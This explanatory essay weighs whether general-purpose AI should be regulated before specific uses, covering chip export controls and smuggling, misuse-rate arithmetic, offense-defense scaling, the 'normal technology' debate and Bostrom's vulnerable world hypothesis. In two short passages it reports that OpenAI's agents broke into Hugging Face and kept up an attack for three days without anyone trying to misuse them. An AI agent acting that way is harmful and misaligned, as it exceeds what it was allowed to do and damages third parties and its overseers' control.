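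The choke point in manufacturing has held because China has not been able to replace the missing chips with its own. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In testimony that June, Feith, who favours strict controls, cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei would produce 1 to 2 per cent as much as the United States.

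Distribution has been much leakier. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's AI computing power. The range is wide because successful smugglers leave few records, but indictments and press investigations alone point to nearly 300,000.

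Comparing countries' trade statistics is a crude version of the bookkeeping that nuclear inspectors do. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Some of the gap could also come from errors and differences in how the two countries record shipments.

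Chinese companies could also legally rent the chips abroad. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, a Wall Street Journal report from November 2026, cites another Institute for Progress estimate that remote access supplies about 24 per cent of China's AI computing power and smuggling about 22 per cent. If the estimate is right, Chinese companies get nearly half of their AI computing power in ways that avoid the ban on direct sales.

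The government itself opened a third route. President Trump allowed sales of Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip but not the best, and from December 2025 to May 2026 officials approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies. Officials may have approved more chips in those six months than smugglers had moved in all the years before, though the approved chips may not all have shipped and the models differ in power. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of export controls, pressed his staff to speed up approvals.

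In November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close the rental route. Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", as The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

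989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives a similar figure of about 750 chips. Training Llama 3.1 405B on that many would take almost five years. But DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips of roughly the same speed, so 750 chips could train it in about five months. The threshold blocks the largest projects but leaves room for efficient ones. BOFIT adds that the shortage has pushed Chinese developers towards innovations of their own.

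The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 2027 to obtain a licence or stop serving them. It is too early to know how well the rule will work. Some people in the industry expect small operators to smuggle their chips into China instead of looking for new customers.

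Enforcement of export controls has been thin. In 2025 the United States had eight officers abroad to cover the whole world, a number due to reach 20 by the end of 2026. One officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check a company's servers. According to an indictment, the company had sent the real servers to China and showed the officer dummies with the real servers' stickers on them. Nuclear inspectors are familiar with this kind of deception, but they also have records of how much uranium should be at a site.

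Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is in, but it opposes the Chip Security Act, a bill that would make such checks compulsory. As of late November, the bill was still before Congress, which may add it to the annual defence bill in December.

The case of chips suggests that a technology has to be scarce to be controlled, and that the more uses it has, the more exceptions the controls need. The November rule exempts chips used for recommending products and videos, because a complete ban would have hit ordinary shopping and social media. Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, run such services and also develop advanced AI models. Officials will have to decide, one application at a time, whether a data centre in Malaysia is running a shopping service or training a model, which they can't tell from a location check.

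## Whether general-purpose technology should be regulated first

Suleyman thinks general-purpose technologies deserve the effort of regulation, even though they are harder to regulate, because their problems spread as widely as the technologies do. An export official might reasonably prefer an easier task, such as inspecting ink factories, which has a decent record, to judging data centres from a distance.

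The proposal to regulate general-purpose technology first makes more sense if it applies only to additional effort. A government that already inspects nuclear plants, licenses medicines and polices chemicals would then assign most of its next hundred officials to general-purpose technology, and to AI in particular. Taken literally, the proposal could also mean moving inspectors from enrichment plants to AI laboratories, which would be reckless.

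### Four premises

The argument for that priority needs four premises:

1. A general capability can cause harm in many settings at once.
2. It can reproduce what a specific tool does, so controlling only the tool leaves a gap.
3. Specific tools more often have a regulator already.
4. Partial control of the general technology is possible and worth its cost.

Harm can occur in many settings at once because many products may depend on the same model. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, discuss this danger in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), using the example of the worms that attacked Microsoft Windows in the 2000s, when one flaw could expose a huge number of computers. A critic can reply that wide use multiplies the benefits too, and that a bank regulator or hospital inspector can deal with each harm where it occurs. But an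 inspector who finds a fault in a hospital's chatbot can't repair the underlying model, and inspectors in twenty industries might each have to discover the same fault. That is a good reason for some public body to examine the model itself, though it doesn't show that general technologies cause more harm in total.

Restricting commercial spyware also leaves a gap if customers can get a general model to write a substitute. The more a task depends on information alone, the larger the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online and governments can still restrict materials and equipment. Their later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), adds that automated tools anyone could download have been better than people at finding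 software flaws for years. The biology argument is strong, at least while laboratory work remains difficult. The hacking argument is weaker, because the older tools mostly find flaws and leave a person to exploit them, whereas GLM-5.3 turned published patches into working attacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that specific activities often have a regulator, but they draw the opposite conclusion. They think the gap in regulation is smaller than it looks, because most high-risk industries have strict rules that apply whether or not a company uses AI. Their best example is self-driving cars. No general AI law was involved when Cruise lost its licence and fell behind its more cautious rival, Waymo.

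Regulating specific uses works when a company adopts AI openly, but doctors have often used it without waiting for their hospitals to adopt it. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that this mostly bypassed institutions. A regulator who approves diagnostic software would have had nothing to approve. There are also exceptions to the premise that specific technologies are easier to contain. Spyware is a specific tool, yet governments regulated it late and loosely.

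The last premise is the most doubtful. Companies and governments have some control over AI while only a few firms hold a model's weights or make the chips, but they have very little once someone publishes the weights. Whether such limited control is worth having depends partly on how much damage each failure does.

### How much misuse can get through

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this. Suppose people try to misuse a technology *n* times a year, each success causes harm *H*, and society will tolerate total harm *L* a year. If a share *s* of the attempts succeeds, the average yearly harm is n × s × H. Keeping that within the limit requires:

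s ≤ L/(nH)

With a tolerated harm of $100 million a year, the limits are:

| Attempts a year | Harm per success | Largest share that may succeed | What that allows on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $1 million | 1 in 100 | 100 successes a year |
| 10,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 success every 10 years |
| 1,000,000 | $1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 100 successes a year |
| 1,000,000 | $1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 success every 10 years |

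Offensive potential raises *H*, and autonomy raises *n*. For example, a person who could attempt one fraud a day can set an autonomous program to attempt hundreds overnight. Because *H* and *n* multiply, a technology that is both dangerous and autonomous needs far stricter control than one that is only dangerous or only autonomous.

Generality doesn't appear in the formula. It can raise *n* by attracting more users, and it means that the stricter filter needed for a low *s* blocks more harmless requests. But a narrow tool with the same *n* and *H* needs the same limit. The model therefore supports stricter rules for dangerous and autonomous technologies, but gives no separate reason to regulate general technologies first.

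A filter that stops 99 per cent of attempts meets only the limit in the table's first row. Adding safeguards helps a great deal if they fail independently. Three such safeguards that each let through 1 attempt in 100 would together let through 1 in a million, which meets the limits in the second and third rows but is ten times the limit in the last.

The model leaves out the benefit to defenders. If they use the same technology to prevent $500 million of damage a year, society could accept $600 million of misuse and be no worse off than under the original $100 million limit. The permitted share would then be six times as high. Tighter restrictions might also reduce the damage defenders prevent, so the lowest possible *s* isn't always the best one.

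A count of misuse attempts also leaves out harm that nobody intended, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone trying to misuse them.

Finally, the model treats failures as separate events, when a single bypass could defeat a safeguard for everyone. In the second row, an average of 1 success in 100,000 attempts could mean one billion-dollar incident every ten years. It could also mean 999 years with no successes, then one in which a widely shared bypass lets 1 per cent of the 10,000 attempts through, causing 100 successes and $100 billion of damage. The damage averages $100 million a year in both cases, but few governments would find them equally acceptable.

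### When attackers and defenders both get better tools

The benefit to defenders varies with how much both sides invest. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) illustrate this with a border wall in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* A wall along half the border is of little use if the invader can go round it. Completing the wall doubles the cost but much more than doubles the protection.

Something similar may happen with software. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one of them at random. An attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If both sides spend the same effort *e*, up to *N*, the attacker can expect this many usable flaws:

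e × (N − e)/N

With ten flaws, an effort of 2 on each side leaves the attacker with 1.6 exploitable flaws on average. An effort of 5 leaves 2.5, and an effort of 8 leaves 1.6 again. At 10, the defender finds every flaw and the attacker has none left to exploit. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first and the defender later. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this *offensive-then-defensive scaling*.

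Defence doesn't always gain the advantage as both sides invest more. For that to happen, defenders must be able to win at any point they fully cover, and they must eventually be able to cover every point. Missile defence probably fails the second condition. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. On average, one missile in 25 gets through, so an attack with 100 missiles lands four and an attack with 1,000 lands 40, even though the defender has also fired ten times as many interceptors. To cover every path, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way.

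The software result also rests on generous assumptions. The simple version assumes that finding a flaw means repairing it everywhere and that no new flaws are added, although real companies release new code all the time. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider the short-term effect of automation ambiguous. More searching favours the attacker at first, but if both sides use similar tools, they may find the same flaws, which favours the defender. In the long run, Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

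*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) raises a more practical problem, which is that companies have to spend the money. In the ten-flaw example, an attacker with an effort of 5 against a hospital with none gets five usable flaws, twice as many as against a defender that matches that effort. More powerful tools don't help that hospital until someone pays for it to use them.

Defenders seem to be in a weaker position in biology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example that even a very capable protein model may fail to find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage. A single general-purpose model can therefore help defenders in one field and attackers in another, which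 is a good reason to set limits by capability. For example, a developer might give network engineers early access to hacking tools while restricting help with virology.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor think governments should mostly stop trying to limit who can obtain powerful AI. They call AI a normal technology, like electricity and the internet, whose effects were enormous but arrived gradually because people had to build products and reorganise their work around them.

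They distinguish two policies. *Nonproliferation* limits the number of people and organisations with powerful AI, for example through licences, export controls or a ban on open-weight models. *Resilience* prepares society to withstand harm, whatever its source.

One argument against nonproliferation uses the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends a deceptive email to steal a password. The criminal might ask a model to summarise an employee's public posts and then to write a friendly message about a conference. Neither request is harmful in itself, and a marketing department might make both. The model cannot detect the harmful plan because it exists only in the criminal's program. A developer can make the model refuse to write any persuasive email, including legitimate ones, or accept that some phishing will get through.

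They would therefore put the main defences downstream, closer to the target. Email filters can catch suspicious messages, browsers can block fake websites, and operating systems can limit what an attacker can access with a stolen password. These defences also work against criminals who write their own emails.

Narayanan and Kapoor, like Toner, doubt that anyone could enforce nonproliferation for long, since training keeps getting cheaper. If governments relied on it and a thief then published a model's weights, everyone would be unprepared at once. Restricting access would also let fewer outside researchers study the most capable models for safety problems.

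Instead of restrictions, they want early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections, more technical expertise in government, and money for defenders to adopt AI. They would also promote competition and open models, but more cautiously, because they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control if anyone ever built one.

The argument is convincing for phishing, but less so when the harmful step is visible in the request itself, as with a working attack on a power station's control software, or when downstream defences take years to build. Narayanan and Kapoor would object to basing policy on a guess about the odds of such an attack. They argue that estimates of catastrophic AI risk have no good foundation because there is no set of similar past events to count. This objection also applies to *n* and *H* in the model above, so the formula can show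 how the required control changes as the danger grows, but not how great the danger is.

Their critics mostly object to the word "normal". The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, argues that the most aggressive adopters, not the most careful, will set the pace. A hospital may spend years approving a prediction tool, but AI laboratories face few such obstacles and can use their own models at once. The group expects AI to begin improving itself within two to ten years. If it does, slow adoption elsewhere would offer little protection.

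In November 2025 both sides published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until it can do almost everything the best people can, and that things would not be normal if such a system arrived within a decade. They also agreed that frontier developers should have to disclose their safety measures, that independent auditors should test the systems, and that nobody should give today's AI autonomous control of critical systems. This supports a modest version of the priority argument, because even the leading opponents of restricting access want some rules aimed specifically at frontier developers.

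The joint article also predicted that AI would remain mostly a tool in the meantime, unable to operate by itself for long periods. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents kept up an attack on Hugging Face for three days. This counts against the forecast, although three days of hacking is far from doing everything people can do. The attack also gave some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because Hugging Face used an open model to defend itself.

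In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the American journalist Derek Thompson calls the "normal technology" essay one of the wisest pieces he has read on AI, then asks what follows if it is wrong. According to Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, he thinks that AI differs from earlier general technologies because dangerous abilities can emerge that even its developers don't foresee, and that this justifies "extraordinary" rules about what companies may sell.

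The reply gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary:

- It restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened yet.
- It burdens people who wouldn't be responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses the normal process of making law.

The more of these apply, the stronger the justification needs to be. All three apply to the June 2026 export order. Lutnick acted on a feared misuse, cut off customers who had done nothing wrong, and imposed the order by private letter.

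Kapoor and Narayanan concede more here than their general position suggests. They accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time. They also call chip export controls modest, but doubt that these keep dangerous abilities out of reach for more than a few months. The remaining dispute is largely about how governments should use that time.

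They also acknowledge that governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a company quickly and alone. This is a problem for their proposal. If Congress never pays for the hospital's security staff, a delay in releasing the model may be the only protection the hospital gets.

*AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, rejects their comparison with past technologies but thinks their policy conclusions may be right. It reasons that slowing the development of defences would be especially dangerous if AI is abnormal and adversaries are racing ahead.

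### Easy nukes and constant surveillance

Resilience is of little use against a weapon that one person can make and that would kill almost everyone. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether such a weapon might exist. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it.

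Bostrom imagines that anybody could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Secrecy would fail because other physicists would discover the method. Even if governments tried to confiscate the world's glass, extortionists, fanatics and curious people would still destroy cities. In reality, nuclear weapons turned out to need scarce material, which Bostrom considers lucky.

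Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop every individual from committing a forbidden act, no world body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

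Bostrom's reasoning fits the L/(nH) model well. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to make a weapon. Civilisation would probably survive if the weapon were a bulky, fairly small nuclear bomb, but it would probably not last more than a few years if the weapon were a pathogen that could kill billions from a single release. Both weapons are equally hard to make, but the pathogen's *H* is so large that no realistic policing could keep *s* low enough.

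Bostrom suggests that something like a "High-tech Panopticon" would be needed. Everyone would wear a device round the neck with cameras and microphones, AI would monitor the recordings, and officers would investigate anything suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. It would have to be in place before an emergency, because the warning might come only days or hours ahead. A government might therefore build the system early and leave it mostly unused, though Bostrom acknowledges that this would give any future tyrant a ready-made tool.

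*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that few people want a global catastrophe and that continued technological development isn't inevitable. Bostrom replies to the first point that a few may be enough. One person in a million would be about 8,000 people worldwide. He thinks that even halving the number of such people might reduce this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because some weapons would need only one user. Most of the 8,000 would presumably lack the skill or patience for a year-long project, but an easily made weapon would require little of either. Bostrom partly agrees with the second point. He considers a halt to all technology hopeless and ruinous, but wants to slow dangerous technologies, such as laser enrichment of uranium, and speed up protective ones.

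Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a poor argument for regulating general technologies first. His imaginary glass-and-battery bomb has a single purpose, and it is impossible to contain because its ingredients are everywhere. His reasoning supports giving priority to any technology that makes mass destruction easy, whether narrow or general. General-purpose AI would qualify if it helped people discover or build such weapons, which developers can at least test for.

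An unproven hypothesis also doesn't justify filming everyone. Bostrom doesn't claim that it does, and he leaves the overall balance of arguments undecided. Some of his smaller proposals are much easier to accept. For example, he suggests having a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a machine to do it.

### Who controls the controls

A government that could watch everyone, or decide who may use each new model, would itself be a danger. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a bad ideology that captured it might never face a rival. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restricting AI will leave a few companies with most of the market and knowledge.

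Concentration also makes failures larger. Suppose 1,000 hospitals all use one supplier's model, which has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year. About once a century, all 1,000 would lose it at the same time. If ten independent suppliers with the same failure rate each served 100 hospitals, failures would still affect an average of ten hospitals a year, but each would usually affect only 100 hospitals. The other 900 could lend staff and take patients.

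Spreading powerful models among more developers makes it more likely that a thief will get one. If each developer has a 2 per cent chance of losing its weights to a thief in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft is about 10 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with fifty. Narayanan and Kapoor admit an inescapable conflict between keeping AI in few hands, which might help to control a superintelligence, and making it widely available, which protects people from the powerful.

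Rules differ, however, in how much power they concentrate. A duty to publish safety tests gives outsiders information without changing who makes the decisions. A licensing system lets officials decide who may compete, and its costs may favor large companies over small ones. A private list of approved customers lets officials or executives reward their friends. The fear of concentrated power is therefore a strong objection to the June order and to Bostrom's Panopticon, but a weak one to disclosure and audits.

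### Harms that are already here

Many people who oppose restricting models still want tough rules on what people do with them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that if AI is a normal technology, then discrimination, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than a machine takeover. A commentary in Jotwell, a journal in which legal scholars recommend each other's work, says their argument against drastic regulation doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. Someone whose face appears in a fake pornographic video needs a law that gets the video removed and punishes whoever made it, which a compute threshold would not do.

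Specific uses of AI plausibly cause most of its harm today, but nobody has a reliable count. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, depends on news reports, so it includes whatever journalists found interesting. A faked video of a politician is likely to be included, but if a faulty program wrongly refuses loans to ten thousand people, they may never learn that a program was involved, and the case may go unreported.

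Present harm is good evidence of where people need help now, but even a perfect count of it would be a poor guide to the rare disasters that make *H* very large. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a regulator who ranked dangers by last year's deaths would put ladders well above nuclear weapons.

Rules about uses can also be too broad. Narayanan and Kapoor note that an insurer might use AI to reject claims or just to read scanned forms, so a law that labels all of insurance high-risk would burden both uses. Some harms are hard to trace to a cause. Researchers still disagree about how much damage social media feeds have done, which is partly why regulators have been slow to act on them. When a self-driving car hits someone, by contrast, investigators can usually find out why, and the company's reputation suffers at once.

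Rules for general-purpose models and rules for specific uses need different staff. An employment inspector can examine a recruitment program without knowing how to test a model's hacking ability, and a security expert may know nothing about discrimination law. But the two kinds of rules still compete for money and lawmakers' time. In the European Union, the rules for general-purpose models have taken effect while those for high-risk uses have been postponed, so a person rejected by a biased recruitment program still has to rely on older discrimination law.
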